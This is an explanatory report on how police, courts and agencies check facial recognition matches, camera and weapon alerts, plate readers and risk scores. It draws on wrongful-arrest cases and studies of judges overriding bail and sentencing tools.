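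### The second check and the supervisor

Under the NYPD policy, other analysts peer-review any candidate who passes the first comparison. They receive a face that a trained colleague has already picked, which is worryingly similar to the labeled pairs in Howard's experiment. The description of peer review does not require the second analyst to work without knowing the first one's choice. A department could get a more independent opinion by giving the second analyst the whole unmarked candidate list and seeing whether they pick the same face, or any face.

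When analysts disagree, the supervisor tells staff to continue investigating the candidate. This is defensible because dropping a real suspect is also a mistake. But the detective should know that a trained analyst judged the two faces to be different people. The policy lists the picture and the warning among the contents of the detective's report, but does not mention disagreement between analysts.

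British practice has fewer stages of review, at least as the government describes it. According to the official guide *Police use of facial recognition*, the investigator sends the images to someone trained in facial recognition, and an operator verifies any match before passing it on.

In New York, the NYPD's inspector general, who belongs to the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on the department's facial recognition practices on November 17, 2026. The report found that the police largely comply with the surveillance law but have gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). About a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went without the supervisor's review that the policy requires, according to CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which relies on press coverage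 of the report.

Legal Aid had complained about the same division a year earlier. Most of the department's searches happen elsewhere, however. The official face unit carried out about 26,000 analyses in 2025, and the one-third figure does not apply to those, so it would be wrong to conclude that thousands of searches skipped review. A skipped review also does not mean that the match was false.

In Britain too, inspectors found that police do not always log their searches, so someone can become a suspect with no record of why, according to CaraComp. ICO audits found that forces complied with the rules less well when searching stored images than when using live facial recognition, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* includes clear record keeping among the improvements the ICO asked for. The difference may be because live cameras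 attract most of the controversy, so forces expect the public to ask about them, while hardly anyone sees an analyst searching stored images at a desk.

### Finding independent evidence

The police still have only one piece of evidence, a resemblance, no matter how many people have compared the two faces. Evidence is independent of the match if an innocent lookalike would be no more likely to produce it than anyone else. Examples include the suspect's fingerprints at the scene, their phone being there at the time of the crime, and stolen goods in their home. A similar haircut adds little, because the analyst probably already considered it when comparing the faces.

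A witness's identification of the suspect is weaker evidence when facial recognition software supplied that suspect. In a photo lineup, the suspect appears among several people, often five, whom the police know to be innocent. A witness who is guessing will choose one of those five most of the time, so choosing the suspect is normally evidence of guilt. But the software selected the suspect for looking like the culprit, while the other five only had to fit a general description. An innocent suspect may then be the best likeness in the lineup, and a witness with an honest but hazy memory will pick the same wrong person as the software, for the same reason. Showing the witness only the suspect's photo is worse, because a witness who is guessing can't reveal it by choosing someone known to be innocent. The witness may also later mistake a memory of the photo for a memory of the crime, so asking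 again in court doesn't help.

Robert Williams's case in Detroit was more extreme, because the witness who identified him had not seen the crime. In 2018, someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola store. A facial recognition search using a grainy frame from the store's video led to an old driver's license photo of Williams. Detectives put the photo in a lineup of six and showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the video. She picked Williams. In January 2020, officers arrested him outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The contractor had in effect repeated the software's comparison using the same poor footage, but the police counted her choice as a second piece of evidence.

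Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in 2024 and accepted new rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result, or because of a lineup that directly follows one. Before they hold a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime. The department also agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to get an arrest warrant. The lineup rule is probably the most useful because it makes detectives find other evidence before they ask a witness to identify the suspect, and a detective who already has a confident witness has much less reason to look for an alibi.

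In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for allegedly exposing himself in Manhattan. The victim had picked him from a photo lineup after a facial recognition search. The Chief reports that Williams told CBS New York he is 6 feet 2 inches tall, eight inches taller than the man police wanted. Police held him for two days. His lawyer, Diane Akerman of Legal Aid, says prosecutors continued the case after the defense gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. A court eventually dismissed the case.

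A cropped picture of a face doesn't show height, so even a flawless analyst could have approved this match. But the detective had the victim's description and could have compared it with the man before arresting him. This kind of failure is easy to find afterwards because the file shows that the suspect doesn't fit the description.

The British inspectors found a milder form of the same problem. Bot Mutiny quotes their finding that some investigators "didn't always carry out enough corroborative enquiries" before acting on possible matches. Pete Fussey, a University of Southampton professor who used to advise the police on facial recognition, said the inspectors' examples included investigators who took the computer's suggestions at face value.

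An officer requesting an arrest warrant may have to condense all of this into a few sentences for a judge. A judge who reads only that a witness identified the suspect cannot tell that software chose the suspect first. To review the request properly, the judge would need to know which picture the police searched with, which databases they tried, whether any search failed, and what evidence they had before the lineup.

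### What the police say

The NYPD maintains that "no one has ever been arrested solely based on facial recognition results." That could be true even of Trevis Williams's arrest, because the victim also picked him from the lineup. Any additional evidence means an arrest was not based "solely" on the match, even if that evidence depends on the match. An NYPD spokesperson said the department was reviewing the inspector general's report.

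The department has also told FOX 5 NY that its searches produced leads to murderers, rapists, burglars and missing people. In Britain, the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites the case of Craig Walters, who followed a woman off a bus and attacked her. South Wales Police ran a facial recognition search on security camera images and arrested him within 48 hours, and he received a life sentence in 2021. The factsheet also cites a study by the same force in which identifications typically took minutes with facial recognition and around 14 days without it. On November 4, 2026, a week before the inspectors' report came out, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credited the technology with helping to catch thousands of dangerous criminals every year and announced an independent watchdog.

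These searches almost certainly help solve serious crimes. An attacker who is in custody after two days instead of fourteen can't attack anyone during the twelve days between. But the South Wales figures measure how quickly police get a name, whether or not it is the right one.

After tests found bias in the national database's software, the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reported that British police were also confident that their training, processes and practices protected the public from it. The government still asked for an inspection, which found weaknesses in those practices. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said the police remained committed to ethical and proportionate use.

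Legal Aid counts seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years. Comparing that with the about 26,000 analyses in a single year is a poor measure of accuracy, because the seven are only the cases that one organization has seen and most searches never lead to an arrest. A useful error rate would require the number of people police arrested after a match and the number of those who turned out to be innocent. The NYPD once kept some figures on accuracy. According to Amnesty International, which analyzed more than 2,700 of the department's documents with another campaign group, it stopped in 2015 after finding that the error rate was too high.

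## Responding to live alerts from cameras and sensors

An officer who gets an alert from a live camera has to decide what to do before the person is out of sight, while a detective who gets a name from a stored photo can spend a week finding out where that person was. Someone walking at a normal pace covers about 20 meters in 15 seconds. License plate readers and weapon detectors put officers under the same time pressure.

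### From the alert to the stop

In live facial recognition, part of the review happens before police switch on a camera. They choose a location, draw up a watchlist of people they want to find, and set a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the system raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong alerts but misses more wanted people. London's Metropolitan Police typically use 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, and never less than 0.6, according to their *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

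In Western Australia, an officer of at least superintendent rank approves each deployment of live facial recognition, including its location and the categories of people on the watchlist, according to the WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology*. Approval is the only stage without time pressure, and the best time to check things that no one can see in the street, such as whether a warrant is still in force.

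When the system raises an alert, it sends the camera image and the watchlist photo to nearby officers, who compare them. Most people are poor at matching strangers' faces, and the officers also have to do it quickly. They can then dismiss the alert or approach the person. An officer who approaches can see the person's height and build, ask for a name and check it against police records. Officers should consider an arrest only after these checks. The Western Australian force tells the public that an alert alone is not grounds to arrest someone or use any other police power.

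When London police tested fixed cameras in Croydon, staff monitored the alerts remotely while officers waited on the ground, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The remote staff may have a quieter place to compare faces, but an officer who hears of a match over the radio may assume that someone else has already checked it properly.

The later checks can fail too. In 2024 the Metropolitan Police's system mistook Shaun Thompson, a community worker, for his brother, who was on the watchlist. An officer comparing two photos could easily make the same mistake, so officers had to catch the error by talking to him in the street. Police threatened to arrest Thompson when he declined to give his fingerprints, according to CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*. By then, the officers were expecting him to disprove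 the match.

### How rare targets affect the share of wrong alerts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system detects 90 percent of those 20 and raises one false alert for every 10,000 faces. That gives 18 true alerts and 10 false ones, so about 36 percent of the alerts are wrong.

An officer now reviews each alert and rejects 70 percent of the false ones but also, by mistake, 10 percent of the true ones. That leaves three false alerts and about 16 true ones. The review prevents stops of seven innocent people but lets about two wanted people go, and about 16 percent of the stops are still mistaken.

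If police move the same camera to a place where only 2 of the 100,000 people are wanted, it will find 1.8 of them on average and still raise 10 false alerts, so about 85 percent of the alerts will be wrong before review. Review by the same officer would reduce that to about 65 percent, and most of the people stopped would still be innocent. The superintendent's choice of location therefore affects the share of wrong stops more than the officer's review does.

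### What the forces report

The Western Australian trial ran from June 22 to October 31, 2026. The cameras scanned 1,380,882 faces and raised 292 alerts, 9 of which the police count as incorrect. The police made 122 arrests. They give the error rate as 0.00065 percent, which is the nine errors divided by all the faces scanned. Civil Liberties Australia disputes that calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). The arithmetic is correct, but an officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which by the police count is 3.1 percent of the time.

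The Metropolitan Police's figures are even better. According to POST, 10 of the force's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, or about 0.5 percent. In an April 2026 statement, the force reported 12 false alerts from more than three million faces "last year," probably for a slightly different period.

Both results are far better than the invented example. Western Australia did better because it had one false alert for about every 153,000 faces, instead of one for every 10,000. It did not have more wanted people to find, since its 283 correct alerts come to about 20 for every 100,000 faces, close to the 18 in the example.

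Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm the Metropolitan Police use and found a much higher rate of false alerts, at worst one in 6,000 faces with a watchlist of 10,000 images. At that rate, three million faces would produce about 500 false alerts. London police normally use a higher threshold, which probably explains much of the gap. Western Australia uses the same vendor's algorithm, and its watchlist had only around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

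A low false alert rate does not make a deployment worthwhile if there is hardly anyone to find. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but had one false match and made no arrests directly from the technology.

The Western Australian figures are also rare evidence of how the human check works. The police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that none of the nine people was arrested or complained, but that each false alert "did result in an interaction." So the officers' first look at the images prevented none of the nine approaches. This seems to be because approaching people was part of the review. The force said in its description of the trial that officers "engaged the individual to verify the alert."

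That is defensible if officers approach people with a polite question. The cameras produced about three alerts per deployment and a false one only every eleven deployments, so officers had little chance to practice spotting mistakes. An officer who accepted every alert would have been right 97 percent of the time. If the reviewer from the invented example had screened these alerts, they would have spared about 6 innocent people a conversation with the police but missed about 28 people the police were looking for. With software this accurate, how officers approach people probably matters more than how strictly they screen the images.

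Officers had many more errors to correct with older software. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials and published their findings in 2019. Of 42 alerts, officers dismissed 16 as not credible and lost 4 people in the crowd. They stopped the other 22 people, and 14 were the wrong person. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026) compares this result with the Western Australian figures. Officers caught at most 16 of 30 false alerts, or just over half, assuming all 16 dismissed alerts were false.

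### What the counts leave out

A false alert is counted only if someone establishes that it was false. If an officer dismisses an alert after looking at the images, or the person gets away, nobody learns who the person was. In Western Australia, police arrested 122 people, engaged with 146 registered sex offenders and located 10 people to check on their welfare. Together with the nine errors, these outcomes account for 287 of the 292 alerts, assuming nobody falls into two categories, and the force does not explain the other five.

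The counts also leave out wanted people the cameras missed, since a missed person triggers no alert. The National Physical Laboratory found that the algorithm recognized 89 percent of people on a watchlist. If that held in Western Australia, the cameras missed about 35 people besides the 283 they found. The number could be higher, because hats, crowds and poor light make recognition harder outside a test.

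A "true" alert means only that the system correctly matched someone to a person on the watchlist. It doesn't show that the person belonged on the list or that there was a good reason for the stop. The Metropolitan Police's 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. Many of the others may have been useful, such as checks on whether sex offenders were obeying court orders, but the accuracy figure would be the same if they had served no purpose.

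The Metropolitan Police stress that none of their 12 false alerts led to an arrest. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show how many of the 12 people officers stopped, for how long, or whether they threatened anyone with arrest, as they did Thompson.

Small counts are also weak evidence that a system treats groups equally. Essex Police reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. One error is too few to compare error rates between groups. If a system recognizes one group less reliably, the main result may be missed suspects, which street statistics do not include. Essex Police later paused its deployments because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks, as the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms.

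### License plates

A plate reader converts a picture of a license plate into text and compares the text with a list of stolen or wanted vehicles. Its alerts should be the easiest to check, because an officer can read the plate and see what kind of vehicle it is on. But the list may be out of date, and two U.S. states can issue the same plate number.

On August 2, 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, stopped Brittney Gilliam, who was taking her six-year-old daughter, her sister and two nieces to a nail salon. Gilliam was driving an SUV with Colorado plates, but the plate number matched that of a stolen motorcycle from Montana. Officers drew their guns and made the family lie face down in a parking lot. They handcuffed Gilliam and two of the girls, aged 12 and 17.

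The officers could have found this mistake by noticing that the vehicle in front of them was not a motorcycle, without comparing faces or talking to anyone. Aurora trained its officers to treat a suspected stolen car as a high-risk stop, with guns drawn, so the most dangerous part of the encounter came before they checked the alert. The police chief apologized and said officers needed discretion to depart from that procedure. In 2024, the city agreed to pay the family $1.9 million.

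In San Francisco in 2009, a license plate reader misread one digit of Denise Green's plate. The officers with the camera couldn't read the plate in the dark and radioed the alert to others. A sergeant pulled up behind her at a red light but did not check the plate himself, and officers held her at gunpoint. The officers with the camera and the sergeant could each have believed that confirming the plate was the other's job. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court let her lawsuit go to a jury and held that an unconfirmed plate alert does not automatically justify a stop.

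### Weapons

Real guns are so rare in most schools that nearly all alerts from weapon detection software will be false, even if the software is very accurate. Yet someone with a real gun could kill people within a minute, so staff have a strong reason to call the police first and look at the picture afterwards.

In October 2025, the software flagged a 16-year-old student's empty bag of Doritos as a possible weapon at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The vendor, Omnilert, said its own reviewers saw the image first and passed it to the school district's safety team. That team decided there was no weapon and canceled the alert. But the principal, who did not realize the alert had been canceled, contacted the school's police officer, who called the local police for help. They arrived with guns drawn and handcuffed the student.

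The safety team's review was correct, but it didn't help the student because the alert had already reached people who could act on it, and the cancellation did not reach all of them. The case might even count as a success in statistics on the quality of review, because a human caught the false alarm. The vendor said the system had worked as intended. The review could have helped the student only if the principal had waited for the result, or if whoever canceled the alert had made sure that everyone who received it knew it was canceled.

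The police had a last chance to catch the error when they arrived, as they did with Gilliam. But an officer who believes a teenager has a gun will not walk up and ask what he is holding. The more dangerous the reported threat, the less an agency can rely on officers to catch a mistake at the scene, and the more it needs to verify the alert reliably before sending them.

### The courts and the planned British law

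Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition in Cardiff in 2017 and 2018. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favor in August 2020. It found that the rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and that the force's data protection assessment was inadequate. It did not find the effect on Bridges's privacy disproportionate.

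The court also held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their work may affect people of different races and sexes. The force had never properly tried to find out whether the software was biased, and the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The lower court had been reassured by the human check, under which two people, at least one of them a police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The Court of Appeal accepted that this could be an important safeguard but said it did not satisfy the duty, noting that humans also make mistakes, particularly when they identify people.

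The court said that a police force has to investigate whether its software is biased and cannot leave this to officers in the street, who see only one alert at a time. It did not find that the software in this case was biased.

Thompson brought the second case with Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. On April 21, 2026, the High Court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy. The judges rejected the argument that the policy gives officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom they use the cameras, according to Local Government Lawyer. They described the risk of racial discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted," as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that the narrow challenge left significant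 questions unanswered. The case was about whether the policy was clear enough, so the judgment is weak evidence of how well officers check alerts. The High Court also could not overturn what the Court of Appeal had said about bias in Bridges.

In November 2026, the Home Office announced proposals for a law specifically on police use of biometrics. Police could use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people might be in the area, which would rule out some of the deployments where most alerts are likely to be false. Independent testers would have to examine the technology for bias, which addresses the failure in Bridges. A statutory code would set standards for all forces, and the new watchdog could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology if it breaks the rules.

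The announcement sets no standard for the officer's check, though the code could add one. Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, welcomed the plan but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice. When he published his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) on November 17, he was still waiting for the government to put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. He had also watched recent live deployments and found that practice differed between police forces.

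## Deciding on detention, sentence or supervision with a risk score

Courts and agencies use risk scores to decide on bail, sentences, prison placement, parole and supervision. An officer who stops someone after a camera alert usually learns within minutes whether it is the right person, but a judge has no similarly quick way to check a risk score. Officials can nearly always depart from the score. Researchers have studied these departures more closely than almost any other kind of human review, and most of the officials they studied did not improve on the score.

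### From a criminal record to a recommendation

Most risk scores used in courts are simpler than the term "AI" suggests. They are points systems built with old statistical methods, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). Developers search the records of past defendants for facts associated with missed hearings or new arrests, then assign points to each fact.

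One of the best-known risk scoring tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which more than 40 US counties use. It adds up points for nine facts, such as the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court. It produces one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and an indicator for violent crime.

A second step turns the scores into a recommendation. In the simplified version that *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) analyzes, the tool recommends release on a signature bond, with no cash up front, if both main scores are below 5. Otherwise it recommends cash bail. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own table for converting scores into recommendations, as *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) explains. Two defendants with identical records and scores can therefore get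 different recommendations in neighboring counties, because each recommendation combines a prediction with a local policy about how much risk is acceptable.

The predictions are better than guessing, but not by much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 0.64 and 0.73 on the scale used to test the face examiners, where guessing gets 0.5. If one defendant went on to miss court or commit a crime and another did not, such a tool would give the first a higher risk score about two times in three. This leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to do better.

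### What the judge knows that the score does not

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether judges do better than a risk tool. It covers bail decisions in a large, unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommends detention for anyone with the top score for new crime, about 16 percent of defendants, and release for everyone else, usually with regular check-ins.

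The judge gets a report with the scores, the recommendation and all the facts behind them. The report also includes information the tool does not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, whether the defendant has a telephone, and any concerns raised by the pretrial officer who prepared it. In one example, the tool recommended releasing a defendant on the condition of reporting in person. But the report also described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering children, and the officer noted a threat to others, signs of mental illness and an earlier release on similar charges. The officer advised the judge to override the tool.

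Extra information can also favor the defendant. Kentucky's tool counted the lack of a permanent address as a sign that someone would miss court. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who ran the Bail Project's work there, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients came back to court with the organization's help. A judge who knew a defendant had such help could reasonably give less weight to the missing address.

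The city's judges had little chance to learn such things. They generally decided from the report before the hearing, which took less than five minutes over a video link. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the public defender said little. So the study tests judges who had one page of information beyond what the tool used, and it can't show how well they would do after a proper hearing.

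### Comparing 62 judges with the tool

The judges reversed 12 percent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain. The tool recommended release about five times as often as detention, so out of every 100 defendants, the judges detained about 10 whom it would have released and released about 9 whom it would have detained. Overall, they were no more lenient than the tool, and they detained about as many people as it would have, though many of the people were different.

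To test whether the judges had picked the right people to release, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. This controlled for strictness, because a judge who releases only half of defendants may see few problems even without being good at telling which defendants are risky.

In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 15 percent. The tool would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 10 of those would have missed court or been arrested again, the tool's rate is 12.5 percent, and the judge's discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.5 percentage points.

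The judge jailed some of the 80 defendants the tool would release, so no one can observe how they would have behaved if released. This is the problem of selective labels. The researchers got around it because the court assigned judges by shift, so each judge saw a more or less random mix of the defendants arrested at a given time. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and their cases show how these defendants behave when almost none are in jail. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all 62 judges and extended the line to the point where a judge would release everyone. They repeated this for each score cutoff to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate.

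The data covered 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the tool's would have been. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The 69 percent figure is much less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way, but the 90 percent figure alone is evidence against the idea that a human check corrects the software.

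The researchers also calculate that if the city had released every defendant, the misconduct rate would have been lower, at 14.7 percent instead of 15.9. That rate is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Because more people would have been free, the total number who did so would still have risen by roughly a tenth. The difference between the two rates is also small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate.

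The judges may have had a different goal, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed hearings. To check this, the researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed hearings, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes, and weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The results barely changed. The city also suits this test because the law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct.

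### What separated the better judges from the rest

The remaining 10 percent of judges beat the tool. This doesn't seem to have been luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half well. The estimates for individual judges are too rough to rank them, so the researchers separated those who very probably did worse than the tool from everyone else, whom they call high-skill.

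The two groups overrode the tool about equally often, and for people with similar scores and records. Experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, though this finding comes from only 62 judges and may not hold elsewhere. An agency would have had a hard time identifying its best reviewers from override rates and résumés.

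The better and weaker judges differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though these are weak predictors of risk. They were easier on defendants with aggravating factors that pretrial officers had flagged, which are stronger predictors. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasized mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay.

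The two groups also attached different conditions to release. For defendants with the same score, weaker judges set money bail about 10 percentage points more often. Better judges were more likely to order supervision, drug or alcohol treatment, or no contact with the victim. These conditions respond to a particular problem, so a judge has to know what the problem is to choose them sensibly.

Judges sometimes hear the case of a person arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which a different judge usually granted. A judge can learn almost nothing about the next defendant from such a case. Yet the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while the better judges' rate did not measurably change.

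### Who gets the blame

That reaction makes more sense if judges are worried about their own position. A judge who releases someone who then kills a person may end up on the news and lose the next election. Jailing someone harmless carries no such risk, because nobody can show that the defendant would have done no harm if released. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) asked whether an official recommendation changes how judges weigh these risks by giving them something to point to if a release goes wrong.

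Kentucky provided an unusually clear test of how recommendations influence judges. Its pretrial officers scored each defendant from 0 to 24 and could tell the judge over the phone whether the risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law kept the scoring the same but added a recommendation against money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, meaning a score below 14. Judges could already hear the risk level, so the recommendation should have had no effect if recommendations work only by informing judges. If they work by letting judges share the blame, judges should have become more lenient, but only with the defendants the recommendation covered.

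Judges became more lenient with low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share who did not have to post money rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Some of this may be because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which a minority had apparently been ignoring. After correcting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cutoff. Leniency also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

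The results rule out the idea that recommendations only give judges information, but they don't prove that judges follow them to avoid blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature and they thought the legislature was entitled to set bail policy. Either way, whoever sets the cutoff has a lot of power over judges' decisions. Kentucky set its cutoff so that 90 percent of defendants got a lenient recommendation, when judges were being lenient with about a third. To match what judges were already doing, the state would have needed a cutoff of 4 instead of 14.

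The effect on who was in jail was smaller. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) used more than a million Kentucky cases to study the same law. Bail decisions changed significantly, but pretrial releases rose only a little, perhaps partly because some defendants would have paid the bail anyway. Missed hearings and pretrial crime went up too. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits, which was easy to do, since a judge could override the recommendation by saying something like "flight risk" on the phone. (Judges also overrode moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones, according to research The Intercept describes.)

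### When a sentence has more than one purpose

Sentencing is a harder test of a risk score because judges may legitimately care about more than risk. In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines. The guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores and raised the maximum recommended sentence for sex offenders with high scores.

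Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people whose scores fell just on either side of a cutoff and who were therefore nearly identical except for the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders who just qualified for an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Sex offenders just above their cutoff got sentences about 34 percent longer. So the recommendations did influence judges, although judges diverted fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders for whom the guidelines recommended it.

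Despite this, the researchers found no reliable fall in reoffending, and about as many nonviolent offenders went to jail or prison as before. Age seems to explain much of this. Young people get high scores because they reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy because young people are less to blame for what they do. If judges had always followed the tool, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 points relative to older ones, but under the judges' actual decisions it rose by 4. Stevenson and Doleac conclude in the version published in 2024 that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

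A researcher who graded these judges only on how well they predict reoffending would count each lenient sentence for a high-risk 19-year-old as a mistake. The judge might consider the sentence just, and data on reoffending cannot settle that disagreement. The Wisconsin court that heard Eric Loomis's appeal took a similar view when it required judges to have reasons for a sentence that are independent of the score. But an agency that adopts a tool to reduce crime should know beforehand whether its officials share that goal. If they don't, the tool will probably reduce crime less than the agency expects.

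The state wanted the sex offender scores to lengthen sentences for dangerous people, but average sentences fell because judges became more lenient with those who scored low. Stevenson and Doleac suggest, though they can't be sure, that a low score may have protected judges politically, which fits Albright's theory.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that, across the field, risk scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Most of this evidence comes from comparing cases after the fact, although *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes an experiment in which a judge received the PSA in randomly chosen cases.

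### Overrides that run one way

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a risk tool since 2012 to recommend whether to detain or release the people it arrests. ICE officers make the decision, and their supervisors can overrule them. In its early years, the tool could recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. Hausman (2025) reports in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* that officers rejected well over half of its recommendations to release people and almost none of its recommendations to detain them.

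In an invented and much milder example, a tool recommends releasing 700 of 1,000 people and detaining 300. Officials reverse 30 percent of the release recommendations and 5 percent of the detention recommendations.

| | Tool's recommendation | Reversed by officials | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 700 | 210 | 505 |
| Detain | 300 | 15 | 495 |

Detention rises 65 percent, from 300 people to 495. The overall override rate of 22.5 percent could be mistaken for a sign of healthy independence. Even officials who reversed 30 percent of both kinds of recommendation would raise detention to 420, because there are more release recommendations to reverse. To leave the total unchanged while still reversing 30 percent of release recommendations, they would have to reverse 70 percent of detention recommendations.

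The officials would also learn very little from their mistakes. They would probably hear about it if one of the 15 people they released committed a crime, but none of the 210 people they detained could prove that they would have stayed out of trouble. Experience would therefore tend to make the officials more cautious, even if they were already too cautious.

ICE officers overrode nearly 22 percent of the risk tool's decisions in its first year but only 7.6 percent after the agency changed the algorithm in 2014, according to a government review described in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. Koulish and Calvo (2021), in *The Human Factor*, found that the officers' disagreements with the tool had fed into harsher scoring rules. At least some of the later agreement therefore came from adapting the tool to the officers rather than from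 greater trust in it. Evans and Koulish, who first made the tool's method public, argue in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) that political preferences shaped the algorithm more than actual risk did.

On June 5, 2017, ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine out of ten cases. Hausman compared decisions just before and just after that date and found that the share of people released fell from around 10 percent to around 5. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. In March 2020, The Intercept reported that ICE's New York office had departed from the tool's recommendations in less than 1 percent of cases since 2017.

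A human still formally made every decision, but the agency had changed its detention policy by editing software, without having to announce a new policy or persuade any officers. This was probably easier because officers, unlike judges, answer to supervisors. Hausman knows of no court where judges almost never override advice to detain.

Judges who decide independently of a risk score don't necessarily make balanced decisions, though. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, a federal judge found that local judges had departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66 percent of the time, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the California Law Review. The finding came in a lawsuit that ended in court-supervised reform of the county's bail system.

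### Spanish police and parole officers

In Spain, the worry is that police change too few scores. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, an officer answers questions about the case in a national system called VioGén, which rates her risk of another attack. The rating determines how much protection she gets, such as how often police check on her. Officers can raise the rating but are not supposed to lower it, and they reportedly leave about 95 percent of ratings unchanged.

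A rule that allows overrides in only one direction is easier to defend here than in immigration detention, because a higher rating mainly takes up police time, while a rating that is too low can leave a woman without protection that would have saved her life. The New York Times reported in 2024 that police near Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid in January 2022, and that her husband killed her seven weeks later. Her death doesn't show that the rating was unreasonable, since some people at low risk will always come to harm. The rule's value depends on whether the 5 percent of women whose ratings police raise are the ones whose risk the questions underestimated. Police could not give every woman the most protection, so raising everyone's rating would not solve the problem.

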